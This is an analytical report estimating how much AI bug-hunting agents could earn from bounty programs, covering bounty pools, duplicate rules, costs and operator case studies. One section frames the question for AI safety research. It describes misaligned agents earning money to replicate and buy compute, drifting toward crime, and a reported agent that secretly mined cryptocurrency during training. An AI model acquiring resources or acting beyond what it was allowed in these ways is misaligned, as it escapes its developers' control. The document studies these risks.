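# How much AI agents could earn from bug bounties as vulnerabilities become scarcer

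## How bug bounties pay and what an earnings ceiling means

A bug bounty is a reward that an organisation pays to an outsider for reporting a security flaw in its software or systems. A standing offer of such rewards is called a bug bounty program. Many programs run on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which receive the reports, help to check them and pass on the money. The outsiders used to be people, but Lee (2026), who runs operations at HackerOne, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that AI-driven reports began to arrive there in volume in February 2026. In the third quarter of that year, HackerOne received 130% more reports than a year earlier, its highest total on record.

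A human bug hunter can work only so many hours, but an operator with enough money can run a thousand agents around the clock. The limit on income then depends less on effort than on how much organisations are willing to pay and their rules for which reports qualify. Any estimate of the most an agent could earn has to start from those rules.

### From a finding to a payment

Suppose an agent is testing a web shop and notices that changing one digit in a web address brings up another customer's invoice. To earn a bounty, the bug must first be in scope, meaning that it affects a system the shop has listed as open to outside testing. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* put every unlisted system off limits and prohibit office break-ins, phishing and network-level denial-of-service attacks. They also state that many accurate observations, such as a missing security header or a detailed error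 message, usually earn nothing because they won't lead to a code change.

If the invoice page is in scope, the agent or its operator files a report. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* call for clear steps to reproduce the flaw or a working proof of concept, which is a demonstration that the shop's staff can repeat. The report then goes through triage, which checks whether it is true, in scope and new, and how severe the flaw is. On programs that use HackerOne's triage service, the platform's analysts check reports first, and the company's security team reviews those that pass. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* tells GitLab staff to "trust but verify" that first check. Lee reports that HackerOne's own AI agents now process close to half of all incoming reports, mostly by closing those that clearly fail.

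Triage ends in a verdict, and HackerOne's *Report States* attach a change in the reporter's public reputation score to each one.

| Verdict | Meaning | Reward | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted ("triaged", then "resolved") | A new, in-scope flaw that the company will fix | Yes, if the program pays | +7 once fixed |
| Duplicate | A real flaw that someone reported first or the company already knew | Normally none | +2 if the original report ends as resolved |
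| Informative | Accurate, but calls for no action | None | 0 |
| Not applicable | No reproducible security flaw | None | −5 |
| Spam | Not a legitimate report | None | −10 |

Submitting many careless reports would lower an agent's reputation score. If all of its failed reports were marked "not applicable", the agent would need at least five accepted reports in every twelve to keep its score from falling. Programs can also require a good record before allowing a submission.

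An accepted report gets a severity rating, which largely determines the reward. Bugcrowd grades flaws from P1 (critical) down to P5 (not exploitable). According to its *Earning Cash Rewards*, the program's owner decides the amount and usually follows the going rate for that grade. Under terms that took effect in May, HackerOne (2026) typically pays within ten business days, once the customer has paid and the recipient has supplied a name, address, tax number where applicable, identity document and photograph. If the recipient refuses, HackerOne may give the reward to a charity. An AI agent has no identity document, so the account must belong to a person or company, or appear to.

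### Why only the first report earns

The central rule in Bugcrowd's terms is that the reward goes to the first eligible person who alerts the owner to a previously unknown issue, provided the issue leads to a change in code or configuration. The owner is paying for a fix, and a second report of the same issue doesn't contribute to it.

Bounty programs therefore pay per fix, so the number of findings can be a poor guide to earnings. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* gives examples. Ten places where an attacker can insert commands into a database query will probably need ten fixes and should earn ten rewards. Fifteen pages that echo an attacker's script back to the visitor, all through the same three parameters, would most commonly earn three rewards. Fifty forms with no protection against forged requests may earn just one, if a single setting turns on the protection everywhere.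 An agent that reported all seventy-five findings might receive fourteen payments.

A few programs relax the rule that only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* has split the bounty between people who report the same flaw within 72 hours of each other. Splitting a bounty changes who gets the money but doesn't increase the total paid.

The rule hurts AI agents more than it did people, because similar tools run on the same code tend to find the same flaws. Lee already sees this in programs that cover open-source software, where several researchers run AI scanners on the same repository and submit more duplicate reports.

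### Which programs pay, and who may enter

Disclosure programs accept reports of flaws but pay nothing, however serious the flaw. The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), from the AI testing tool pwnkit, lists 590 programs visible to an ordinary HackerOne account in May 2026, of which 292 paid and 298 did not. Only 231 of the paying programs were open to new reports at the time. HackerOne has since required identity verification to submit to bounty programs, while disclosure programs remain open to all, so the programs an anonymous agent can most easily report to are the ones that don't pay.

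Public programs take reports from anyone on the platform, while private ones are visible only to researchers the company invites. Every program on HackerOne starts out private. HackerOne warns customers in *Private vs. Public Programs* that going public can bring five to ten times as many reports, which gives some companies a good reason to stay private. Cisco keeps most of its bounties private. Newcomers, whether people or AI agents, compete mainly in public programs, where they face the most competitors.

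### What a hackbot does

A hackbot is an AI agent that searches for security flaws with little or no human direction. Prins's *Welcome, Hackbots* also uses the word for AI assistants. A hackbot first chooses a target by reading program policies for scope, rewards and any ban on automation. It then sends requests to the live system, or reads the source code if it is public, and investigates anything that looks odd.

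To be useful rather than a nuisance, a hackbot must confirm its findings, because language models can produce convincing accounts of flaws that do not exist. XBOW, a company whose hackbot reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard in 2025, leaves this decision to deterministic checks rather than the model. These are fixed programs that give the same answer every time, as NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* explains. For the invoice flaw, such a check might log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice and test whether the right text comes back. The hackbot writes its report only after the flaw is confirmed. The pwnkit developers have built similar checks into their tool, which drops any finding it cannot reproduce and holds back any report that mentions an address outside the scope.

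Companies seem willing to pay for AI-assisted findings. GitHub's *Raising the bar* welcomes them if they come with a working demonstration, and holds the human researcher accountable for their accuracy. HackerOne's 2025 rules, which Prins announced, let hackbot operators earn bounties on the same terms as anyone else but required a human expert to confirm each flaw before submission.

### Why AI safety researchers ask

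A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could do more harm outside their control if it had money. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes a set of abilities called autonomous replication and adaptation, which include making money and using it to get more computing power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds the evolutionary concern that, among many copies of such a system, those that earn more efficiently would displace the rest.

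Bug bounties look like a plausible first source of income for an AI agent because the work is legal, payment happens online, and models have the required skill. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, listed bounties among the legitimate jobs open to a self-replicating AI and guessed that a single large payout could cover several months of computing. Rohlf also thought that such work would probably not pay enough to train new models. The gap between those two guesses is wide, and an earnings ceiling helps estimate where in that range bounty income could fall.

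Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study AI systems that earn enough to cover their own costs. They note that agents still struggle with long, messy commercial work, but need to be profitable in only one narrow field. Bug hunting is about as narrow as such fields get, and a working demonstration settles most disputes about the quality of a report. If the agent depends on a single host or identity-checked account, whoever controls that can still shut it down, however much money it has.

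Crime can pay more than bug bounties. Rohlf put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, and Qu and colleagues expect that agents optimising for revenue may drift towards illicit work if it pays more. A ceiling on bounty income therefore limits what a misaligned agent could earn from legal bug hunting, but not what it could earn overall. The ceiling still matters because legal work is less likely to draw the attention of police and security researchers.

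Researchers have reported an example of this behaviour. A team affiliated with Alibaba said that an agent attempted unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during its training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

### Gross earnings, net earnings and the ceiling

Gross earnings are the sum of all the rewards an agent collects in a given period. Publicity about hackbots is often based on weaker measures. XBOW topped its leaderboard on reputation and never claimed to have topped it on earnings, as *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* points out. The company was operating at a loss when CyberScoop published *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting*.

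Net earnings are what remains after costs. Qu and colleagues count the costs of model usage, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts, and they call an agent self-funding once its expected revenue covers them all. *BountyBench* (2025), a test of agents on real software flaws, uses a simpler calculation. It compares the bounties attached to the flaws an agent found with its token costs, the charge for the text that a model reads and writes, but leaves out the cost of paying anyone to check the findings.

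Once the net figure turns positive, there is little reason to stop at one agent. Thacker, in *This is How They Tell Me Bug Bounty Ends*, predicts that operators will then run as many hackbots as they can. They will run into the ceiling, the amount that no extra effort can push earnings past, because organisations will pay only so much for the flaws that agents can find and are allowed to report. One identity holds the pieces together:

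**net earnings = total pool × reachable share × share won by the fleet − running costs**

The total pool is all the bounty money that organisations pay in a year. HackerOne's programs alone paid $81 million in one recent year, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’*. The reachable share is the fraction of the pool that an AI agent is able and permitted to compete for. A fleet is a group of agents run by one operator or acting for one AI system. The fleet's share is the fraction of the reachable money that it wins.

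The most a fleet of agents can gross is higher than the most it can keep after costs. Suppose the bounty pool is $100 million and agents can reach 40% of it, or $40 million. Suppose also that rivals field the equivalent of 1,000 agents, each agent costs $10,000 a year, and winnings are divided in proportion to the number of agents. A fleet of 1,000 agents then wins half the reachable money, grossing $20 million and keeping $10 million after costs. A fleet of 3,000 wins three quarters and grosses $30 million, but it also costs $30 million, so it keeps nothing. Under these assumptions, no fleet can gross more than $40 million or keep more than the $10 million that the fleet of 1,000 keeps.

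| Factor | What pushes it up | What pushes it down |
|---|---|---|
| Total pool | More paid programs, more accepted flaws, higher rewards | Closures, reward cuts, fewer flaws left to find |
| Reachable share | Policies that allow automation, skill at more kinds of flaw | Bans on automation, private programs, identity checks |
| Share won by the fleet | Speed, accuracy, coverage of many targets | Rival agents, duplicates within the fleet, rejected reports |
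| Running costs | Long searches, failed attempts, human checking | Cheaper models, better choice of targets |

The reachable share is measured in money, so counting programs gives only a rough idea of it. The pwnkit audit found that 131 of the 590 programs (22%) ban automated testing, but if those programs pay the most, an agent would lose access to much more than 22% of the pool.

The factors also depend on one another. Companies pay per accepted report, so the pool can grow when agents find more real flaws, at least until budgets run short and companies lower their rates or pause their programs. The formula should therefore use what companies would pay with the agents already at work, which may be well above or below last year's total. Salesforce, the business software company, pays the rate in force when a report comes in, according to its *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report*.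 Under a rule like that, a fast fleet of agents could file a large batch of reports at the current rates before the company had time to change them.

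## Adding up the bounty money an agent could compete for

Bug bounties have no central record, so estimating the pool means adding up the payments that platforms and large companies disclose. The largest single figure comes from HackerOne, whose programs paid researchers $89.1 million between July 2025 and June 2026. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports in that period. The year before, according to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), its programs paid $81 million on about 84,900 valid reports.

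That works out to $954 per valid report in the earlier year and $966 in the later one. Paid reports probably earn a little more on average. HackerOne's average bounty in 2024–25 was $1,090, most likely higher because some valid reports went to disclosure programs, which don't pay bounties.

### The other large payers

Several technology companies run their own large programs. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, or about $7,900 each. Google paid over $17 million in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, and ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) puts the total at $17.1 million. Meta awarded over $4 million in 2025 (Meta, 2025). Only about 800 of the roughly 13,000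 reports it received that year earned a reward, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Paid Out $4 Million via Bug Bounty Program in 2025* (2025).

Apple discloses running totals, so its yearly spending has to be calculated from the difference between them. By October 2022, Apple had paid nearly $20 million since opening its program to all researchers, and by October 2025 the total was over $35 million. The difference is about $15 million over three years, or $5 million a year. The average since the program opened to all researchers is about $6 million a year.

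The yearly total for Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, is harder to estimate because a handful of very large rewards can change it substantially. Immunefi paid about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs in the first half of 2026, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026), and another $2.32 million in July, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026). At that pace, it would pay about $27 million over the full year. Security Alliance's *Inside Immunefi’s Highest-Paying Bug Bounties of 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 bounties for critical flaws at close to $11 million. Critical flaws have historically accounted for about 88% of the money Immunefi pays out, which suggests a total of roughly $13 million for 2025.

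The estimates for Bugcrowd, Intigriti and YesWeHack are rougher. Intigriti has paid over €60 million in about a decade, or about $7 million a year on average, and has more than 400 active programs. If those programs paid HackerOne's average of $42,000 a year, the yearly total would be about $17 million. YesWeHack has about 130,000 registered hunters (YesWeHack, 2026), compared with Intigriti's 150,000, so the same range of $7 million to $17 million seems reasonable for it. For Bugcrowd, a plausible assumption is 20% to 50% of HackerOne's total, or $18 million to $45 million, though this is the least well-supported estimate in the sum.

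Smaller programs and regional platforms also pay bounties. Wordfence paid $62,174 in March 2026 for reports of flaws in WordPress plugins (Wordfence, 2026). Standoff Bug Bounty, a Russian platform run by Positive Technologies, paid more than 160 million rubles in 2025, or about $2 million. An allowance of $5 million to $25 million covers these and the many companies that pay researchers directly.

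### Money that appears twice

Adding every published figure would overstate the pool because some companies announce payments that a platform has already counted. Salesforce paid over $6.2 million in 2025 through an invitation-only program, and HackerOne lists Salesforce as a key technology customer. HackerOne's total probably includes that $6.2 million, so the table below does not count it separately.

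Some of Microsoft's rewards may also be counted twice, because Microsoft is a client of Intigriti and any rewards it pays through Intigriti would appear in both companies' totals. To allow for this, the low estimate for Intigriti is $5 million, somewhat below Intigriti's historical average.

| Payer | Latest disclosed payments | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | $89.1M, July 2025–June 2026 | $89M | $89M |
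| Microsoft | Over $20M, July 2025–June 2026 | $20M | $20M |
| Google | $17.1M, 2025 | $17M | $17M |
| Immunefi | $13.45M, January–June 2026 | $13M | $27M |
| Apple | Over $35M since 2020 | $5M | $6M |
| Meta | Over $4M, 2025 | $4M | $4M |
| Salesforce | Over $6.2M, 2025 | $0 | $0 |
| Bugcrowd | Assumption | $18M | $45M |
| Intigriti | Over €60M, lifetime | $5M | $17M |
| YesWeHack | Assumption | $5M | $17M |
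| All others | Assumption | $5M | $25M |
| **Total** | | **$181M** | **$267M** |

The first six rows account for $148 million of the low total and $163 million of the high total, so most of the gap between the totals comes from the other organisations, whose yearly payments are guesses. The periods also differ by up to a year, but this matters less because no payer in the table is large enough for a few months' growth to change the total much.

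### A small number of programs pay most of the money

HackerOne had more than 1,950 customer programs in 2024–25. The ten largest paid $21.6 million, or 27% of the platform's total, and the top hundred paid $51.4 million, or 63%. The average across all active programs was about $42,000, but the largest programs pull that figure up. The other 1,850 or so outside the top hundred paid $29.6 million in total, an average of about $16,000 each.

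This makes an agent's choice of targets more important than how many it has. If the ten largest programs on HackerOne barred the agent, it would lose access to over a quarter of the platform's bounty money, far more than if a thousand of the smallest did. An operator also has little reason to pay for a long search of a program that awards only $16,000 a year in total.

Earnings are uneven among the hunters too. HackerOne's top researcher made $1,079,738 in twelve months, while the average was $39,500 and the median $13,800. The company also reports $31.8 million for its top hundred earners and $7.6 million for the top ten. It calls the hundred "all-time" earners, but the sums look more like a single year's, since the top researcher made over a million dollars in twelve months. If so, the top hundred took 39% of the year's bounty money, and the top researcher took 1.3%.

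Immunefi had paid $100.21 million in bounties by mid-2024, according to The Block, and $88.34 million of that went to 641 critical reports. Reports of flaws in websites and applications, the kind most hackbots look for, earned only $3.85 million. Nearly all the rest went to reports of flaws in smart contracts (the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) and in the blockchains they run on. An agent that can't audit smart contracts therefore can't compete for most of Immunefi's bounty money.

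### Why maximum rewards are a poor guide to income

Apple offers up to $2 million for an exploit chain comparable to sophisticated mercenary spyware. Google offers up to $1.5 million for breaking into the Titan M security chip in its phones without any action by the user. Each of these maximums is for one extremely difficult result, and the company may go years without paying it. A $2 million reward paid once a decade would add an average of $200,000 a year to the pool.

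In 2025 Sophos, a security company whose bounty program runs on Bugcrowd, offered up to $80,000 for a flaw in its Windows security product. It received seven valid reports on that product and paid a total of $9,600 for them, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. The whole program, which also offered up to $50,000 on two other products, paid $59,400 that year. About 420 researchers took part, so the average participant made around $140.

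Company-wide offers can also exceed what a company pays out. iTnews' *Microsoft raises Zero Day Quest bug bounties to US$5 million* describes a hacking competition with up to $5 million in rewards. Microsoft paid $2.3 million through its live hacking events, including that competition, in the year to June 2026.

A few very large payments can pull the average reward far above the typical one. For critical flaws at cryptocurrency companies on HackerOne, the average in 2025 was $488,467 and the median was $60,000. For critical flaws at software companies, the average was about $14,000 and the median was $3,000. Wordfence pays much less, with an average reward of $195.52. Averages are useful for planning if an agent will file hundreds of reports, but medians are a better guide if it will file only five.

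### From the total to the reachable pool

An AI agent cannot compete for all of the $181 million to $267 million. Writing *p*, *b*, *h* and *c* for the shares lost to private programs, bans on automation, hardware targets and flaws that need business context:

**reachable pool = total pool × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *h*) × (1 − *c*)**

None of the four shares has a published value in dollars. Each one below is an assumption, with the evidence that bears on it.

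**Private programs.** Public programs make up 9% of YesWeHack's programs and bring in 35% of its reports. YesWeHack says private programs often pay more, so the public share of the money could be below 35%. But good public work tends to lead to invitations to private programs. Of the hunters who submitted their first valid report on YesWeHack's training site in 2025, 76% received one. The low case assumes that agents reach only 35% of the money on HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Intigriti and YesWeHack, and the high case assumes 80%. These platforms supply a little over 60% of the total pool, so *p* is about 40% in the low case and 12% in the high case.

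**Bans on automated testing.** In the pwnkit audit, 22% of HackerOne programs banned automated testing. Those programs may hold more or less than 22% of the money, so *b* ranges from 10% to 40%. Rules against careless AI reports are separate from these bans. For example, YesWeHack will ban hunters who submit AI-generated findings without checking them by hand, but those who check them can still collect rewards.

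**Hardware and physical targets.** Some rewards require a physical device, which a software agent does not have unless someone sets one up. Google and Apple account for at most 12% of the total pool, and much of what they buy concerns browsers and operating systems, which an agent can study without a physical phone. Chip and device makers on the platforms add some hardware rewards. An allowance of 3% to 15% for *h* seems wide enough.

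**Flaws that need business context.** If a shop's checkout accepts two discount codes on one order, the software may be working exactly as its programmers intended. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the shop meant to allow. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 58% of researchers said AI tools were weak at finding such business logic errors.

HackerOne's payments by type of flaw help show how much bounty money this weakness affects. In 2024–25, thirteen common types accounted for $44.8 million in payments, of which 5% went to business logic errors. Another 47% went to flaws in access control and authentication, such as the invoice page that opens for the wrong customer. To find these flaws, an agent may also need to work out who should be able to see what.

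The evidence from 2026 is against excluding most of that 47% from the pool, though doing so might have been reasonable two years ago. Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd, whom Sophos cites, has seen hackers find one way around an authorisation check and then use AI to repeat it across a customer's systems. Flaws of this kind used to take years to surface in a program and can now surface within days. People still seem to find the first example in many of these cases, so some discount is sensible. The high case for the pool assumes that agents miss only the business logic errors, which makes *c* 5%. The low case assumes that they also miss half of the access control and authentication flaws, which makes *c* about 30%.

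| Step | Low case: share removed | Low case: money left | High case: share removed | High case: money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total pool | – | $181M | – | $267M |
| Private programs | 40% | $109M | 12% | $235M |
| Bans on automation | 40% | $65M | 10% | $211M |
| Hardware targets | 15% | $55M | 3% | $205M |
| Business context | 30% | $39M | 5% | $195M |

The reachable pool is therefore an estimated $39 million to $195 million a year. Setting every input halfway between its low and high values gives about $93 million, or 42% of the corresponding total. A figure nearer the middle is more likely, because either extreme would require all the assumptions to err in the same direction.

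Private programs and bans on automation shrink the pool the most. If *b* were 10% instead of 40%, the low case would rise from $39 million to $58 million, and moving *p* to its high-case value would have almost the same effect. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the restrictions are independent. If the programs that ban automation are mostly private, the calculation subtracts some of the same money twice and underestimates the pool.

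### How fast the pool is growing

Microsoft, Google and Salesforce paid record bounty totals in their latest reported years, and Google expects to pay even more in 2026. Payouts may have risen only because researchers found more flaws, so the useful comparison is with the number of reports that companies accepted or rewarded. SecurityWeek's *Meta Paid Out Over $2.3 Million in Bug Bounties in 2024* (2025) is the source for the figures for Meta's earlier year.

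| Payer and latest year | Growth in payouts | Growth in valid or rewarded reports |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, to June 2025 | 13% | 7% |
| HackerOne, to June 2026 | 10% | 9% |
| Meta, 2025 | About 74% | About 33% |
| Standoff, 2025 | 49% | 34% |

Payouts grew faster than reports in every row, so the average payment per report rose. This is mildly encouraging for an agent's operator, because companies were not yet spreading fixed budgets over more flaws. But at HackerOne, the gap between the two growth rates shrank from six percentage points to about one. AI-driven reports arrived there in volume only in the last five months of the period, so the table mostly describes a market in which people did the searching.

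Microsoft's figures are less encouraging. Its payments rose by about 18%, from $17 million the previous year (Microsoft, 2025), but the number of researchers sharing them rose from 344 to 562, so the average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Part of the growth in payments came from accepting reports on more kinds of software. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the wider scope brought in over 300 reports and cost over $800,000. That is roughly $2,700 a report, about a third of Microsoft's average across all reports.

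Bounty budgets don't grow every year. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft paid roughly $13 million in each year from 2020 to 2023, before its payouts rose to $16.6 million and then $17 million.

Rewards have grown fastest for flaws in AI products, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. HackerOne's payments for these flaws rose by 339% in 2024–25, while valid reports rose by 210%, so the average reward increased by about 40%. The surge may already have passed. By HackerOne's 2026 figure, valid AI reports rose by 222% over two years. If the company counted them the same way both times, nearly all of that increase came in the first year.

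At HackerOne's latest growth rate of 10%, the middle estimate of $93 million would grow to about $102 million in a year. At Microsoft's 18%, it would grow to about $110 million. Both are well within today's range of $39 million to $195 million, so over a year or two the rules on access affect how much money an agent could compete for much more than growth does.

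## Estimating what one agent earns after costs

A single agent's share of that money depends on how many of its reports end in a payment, and most don't. The losses at each stage multiply, so the estimate takes the form of a funnel:

**gross earnings = reports × genuine share × (1 − collision rate) × paid share × average bounty**

The genuine share is the fraction of reports that describe a real, in-scope flaw, even if someone else reported it first. The collision rate is the fraction of genuine reports that are duplicates. The paid share is the fraction of accepted reports that earn a bounty. Suppose an agent files 100 reports and half are genuine. At a collision rate of 40%, 20 of those 50 are duplicates and programs accept the remaining 30. If two thirds of those earn an average of $1,000 each, the agent grosses $20,000, or $200 per report filed.

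A smaller share of reports has counted as valid since AI reports began to arrive in volume. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague says that submissions have grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports only 1.9 times, so that share has fallen by about a third. It fell partly because more of the reports are still waiting for a decision or for more information.

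### Three published records

Three operators have published enough data to fill in most of the funnel. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* covers the reports that took the company's hackbot to the top of the US leaderboard in June 2025. FireCompass (2026), another security company, ran its agent on HackerOne from April to June 2026 at a cost of about $5,000 a month. In *we built a hackbot*, two experienced bug hunters, Thacker and JD (2026), describe the system they built alongside other work, which for JD is a full-time job as a cardiologist.

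| | XBOW, to June 2025 | FireCompass, April–June 2026 | Thacker and JD, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | About 1,060 | 150 | 126 |
| Accepted | 433 | 19 | Up to 77 |
| Duplicate | 208 | 58 | 35 |
| Informative or not applicable | 245 | 55 | 14 |
| Undecided | 158 | 18 | Counted among the 77 |
| Collision rate | 32% | 75% | At least 31% |

XBOW and FireCompass were describing products they sell and chose which results to publicise, but the programs that received the reports judged them. Thacker and JD count reports still in review together with accepted ones, so their collision rate will rise if any reports in review turn out to be duplicates.

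### Why the top-ranked hackbot lost money

Programs had fixed 130 of XBOW's 433 accepted reports. The other 303 were "triaged", and most of those had gone to disclosure programs, which don't pay bounties. If all 433 had earned $966, HackerOne's latest average per valid report, XBOW would have grossed about $418,000. Its public profile showed less than $40,000 in bounties from February 2024 to early 2026, or at most $92 per accepted report.

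In 2025, XBOW's bounties didn't cover the cost of running its tool, which founder Oege de Moor described to CyberScoop as "quite compute intensive and not cheap". Some payments were still pending at the time. To reduce costs, XBOW limited the time its agent could spend on each task, and engineers treated more than 100 attempts at one task as a sign that the system needed adjusting.

Accepted reports raise reputation whether or not they pay, so an operator who wants to top the leaderboard has good reason to test unpaid targets, where there may also be less competition. The severity of XBOW's findings probably held down its income too. Of the 885 findings that programs rated in the 90 days before the announcement, 59% were medium.

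Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, describes the platform as a testing ground for new capabilities, so XBOW's losses there are weak evidence about what an agent run for profit would earn. He also says the company would now focus on customers who want their software tested before release. That decision is more informative, because it suggests that a company with one of the best hackbots of 2025 expected to make more by selling its services than by collecting bounties.

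### FireCompass and the break-even bounty

FireCompass has not published its agent's earnings, but its costs and verdicts are enough to work out what the agent needed to earn. Three months at $5,000 cost $15,000, and programs accepted 19 reports. The break-even bounty, the average reward per accepted report at which earnings equal running costs, is:

**$15,000 ÷ 19 = $789**

HackerOne's average bounty in 2024–25 was $1,090. At that rate the agent would have grossed about $20,700 in the quarter and kept about $5,700.

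The same figures give the highest collision rate the agent could survive. FireCompass had 77 genuine finds, made up of 19 accepted reports and 58 duplicates, so:

**break-even collision rate = 1 − costs ÷ (genuine finds × average bounty)**

**1 − $15,000 ÷ (77 × $1,090) = 82%**

The actual rate was 75%. The next table repeats the calculation for other average bounties.

| Average bounty | Accepted reports needed to cover $15,000 | Break-even collision rate | Profit or loss on 19 accepted reports |
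|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 30 | 61% | −$5,500 |
| $789 | 19 | 75% | $0 |
| $1,090 | 14 | 82% | +$5,700 |
| $2,000 | 8 | 90% | +$23,000 |

Seven percentage points is a thin margin at this level of competition. If the share of an agent's genuine finds that earn nothing rises from 75% to 80%, the agent loses a fifth of its income. A rise from 30% to 35% would remove only a fourteenth.

FireCompass blames its duplicates on slow filing. A person had to confirm each finding before submission, and the company paid for one review shift a day instead of three, so real flaws sat in a queue while competitors reported them. More reviewers would have helped, but they may not have earned enough to cover their salaries. FireCompass puts a junior tester's salary above $5,000 a month, so two more shifts would have cost at least $30,000 a quarter. At $1,090 per accepted report, covering that cost would have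 meant turning 28 of the 58 duplicates, nearly half, into accepted reports. Competitors running similar tools on the same targets would presumably have been speeding up too.

### Costs and risks outside the calculation

FireCompass's blog describes the agent's $5,000 monthly budget as "cloud and AI compute", but its press release, *FireCompass' AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026), says the sum also covers human oversight. The cost of that oversight is large enough to determine whether the agent made money.

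In Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* (2026), Steven Yu of the security company TrendAI says that his team spent 30 to 60 minutes verifying each WordPress plugin flaw by hand. At that pace, checking 150 reports would take 75 to 150 hours and, at $60 an hour, cost $4,500 to $9,000. The break-even bounty would rise to between $1,026 and $1,263, and FireCompass's estimated profit of $5,700 would become anything from a profit of $1,200 to a loss of $3,300. Hiring a full-time reviewer at $5,000 a month instead would double the quarter's costs and raise the break-even bounty to $1,579.

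At $1,090 per paid report, FireCompass's agent needed 14 of them to cover its computing costs. It lost money if more than five of its 19 accepted reports went to disclosure programs, which don't pay. Like XBOW, FireCompass was competing for leaderboard positions, which gave it a reason to test unpaid targets. About 30% of XBOW's accepted reports had led to a fix, and most of the rest were unpaid. If only 30% of FireCompass's accepted reports earned a bounty, it would have grossed about $6,200 for the quarter.

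Eighteen of the 150 reports were still open at the end of the quarter. If programs accept them at the same rate as the 132 already decided, two or three more will earn bounties, adding about $2,800. Even if programs accepted all 18, which is unlikely, the break-even bounty would fall only to $405.

**Uneven rewards.** Eighteen rewards of $500 and one of $11,710 also average $1,090. Without the large reward, the agent would earn $9,000 before costs and lose $6,000 after them, so an agent that is profitable in the long run could still lose money in several quarters.

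The $15,000 also excludes the cost of building the agent. FireCompass used the engine behind its commercial product, which included small models it had trained for security tasks and several rule-based controls on what the agent could do to live systems. An operator starting from nothing would have to build or buy an equivalent.

### What it costs to find a flaw

Agents generate many more suspicions than reports. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, call these suspicions candidates and argue that cost per candidate is the wrong measure, because someone has to check the false ones too. Their formula for the cost of a validated finding is:

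**(cost of generating candidates + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of candidates × share that are real)**

Suppose each candidate flaw costs $2 in tokens and takes half an hour to check at $60 an hour, for a total of $32. If one in five is real, each real flaw costs $160. Cheaper tokens would barely lower that cost, since checking accounts for $30 of every $32, but it would fall if more of the candidates were real.

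Thacker and JD were in roughly this position. About 80% of their hackbot's raw findings were false, including harmless error messages that it had described as critical. They added a second agent solely to disprove the first one's findings, and the false share fell to about 60%. In the example, that would cut the cost per real flaw from $160 to $80, not counting the cost of the second agent's tokens.

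To get the cost per accepted report, a bug hunter also has to divide the cost of finding a genuine flaw by the share of those flaws that are not duplicates. An $80 cost per flaw rises to about $118 per accepted report at XBOW's duplicate rate, and to about $325 at FireCompass's. The program bears the cost of the maintainer's triage and repair work, so it doesn't reduce the hunter's earnings, although Pesoli and colleagues include it in the cost of an accepted report.

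#### Easy and hard targets

Token costs vary widely with the target. The WordPress project, run by TrendAI and CHT Security, found more than 300 critical flaws in 72 hours at an average of about $20 in tokens each. Manual checking adds $30 to $60 per flaw, for a total of $50 to $80. Wordfence's average reward of $195.52 would cover these costs if 26% to 41% of the flaws earned a reward, depending on the cost of checking. But 300 such rewards would total about $59,000, close to the $62,174 that Wordfence paid to all researchers in March 2026. Yu warned that the $20 figure depends on the uneven quality of WordPress plugins and may not apply to other software.

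At the expensive end, Hacktron, a company that builds hacking agents, puts the cost of one working browser exploit at about $2,283 in API fees, which a model's developer charges for access by software. The exploit targeted an older version of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. Covering that cost would take a much larger reward than the average, even before counting the cost of failed searches.

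Failed searches can account for most of an agent's costs. In October 2025, Anthropic ran agents on 2,849 recently launched smart contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, and the run with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476. That is $1.22 per contract but more than $1,700 per flaw, because nearly all the contracts yielded nothing. In a simulated theft, the resulting exploits could have taken $3,694, which is $218 more than the run cost. That amount was not a bounty, but a bounty hunter would face the same search costs.

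#### Logging in and knowing when to stop

Thacker and JD spent a surprising amount of money on getting their hackbot logged in to websites. Many valuable flaws are visible only to a logged-in user, but websites are good at recognising automated browsers. At one point, the hackbot was spending 80% of its tokens on trying to log in. They solved the problem by having a separate agent keep accounts logged in, using an ordinary Chrome browser on one physical computer, and pass the sessions to the hackbot. They say this improved their findings more than any other change, including changes of model.

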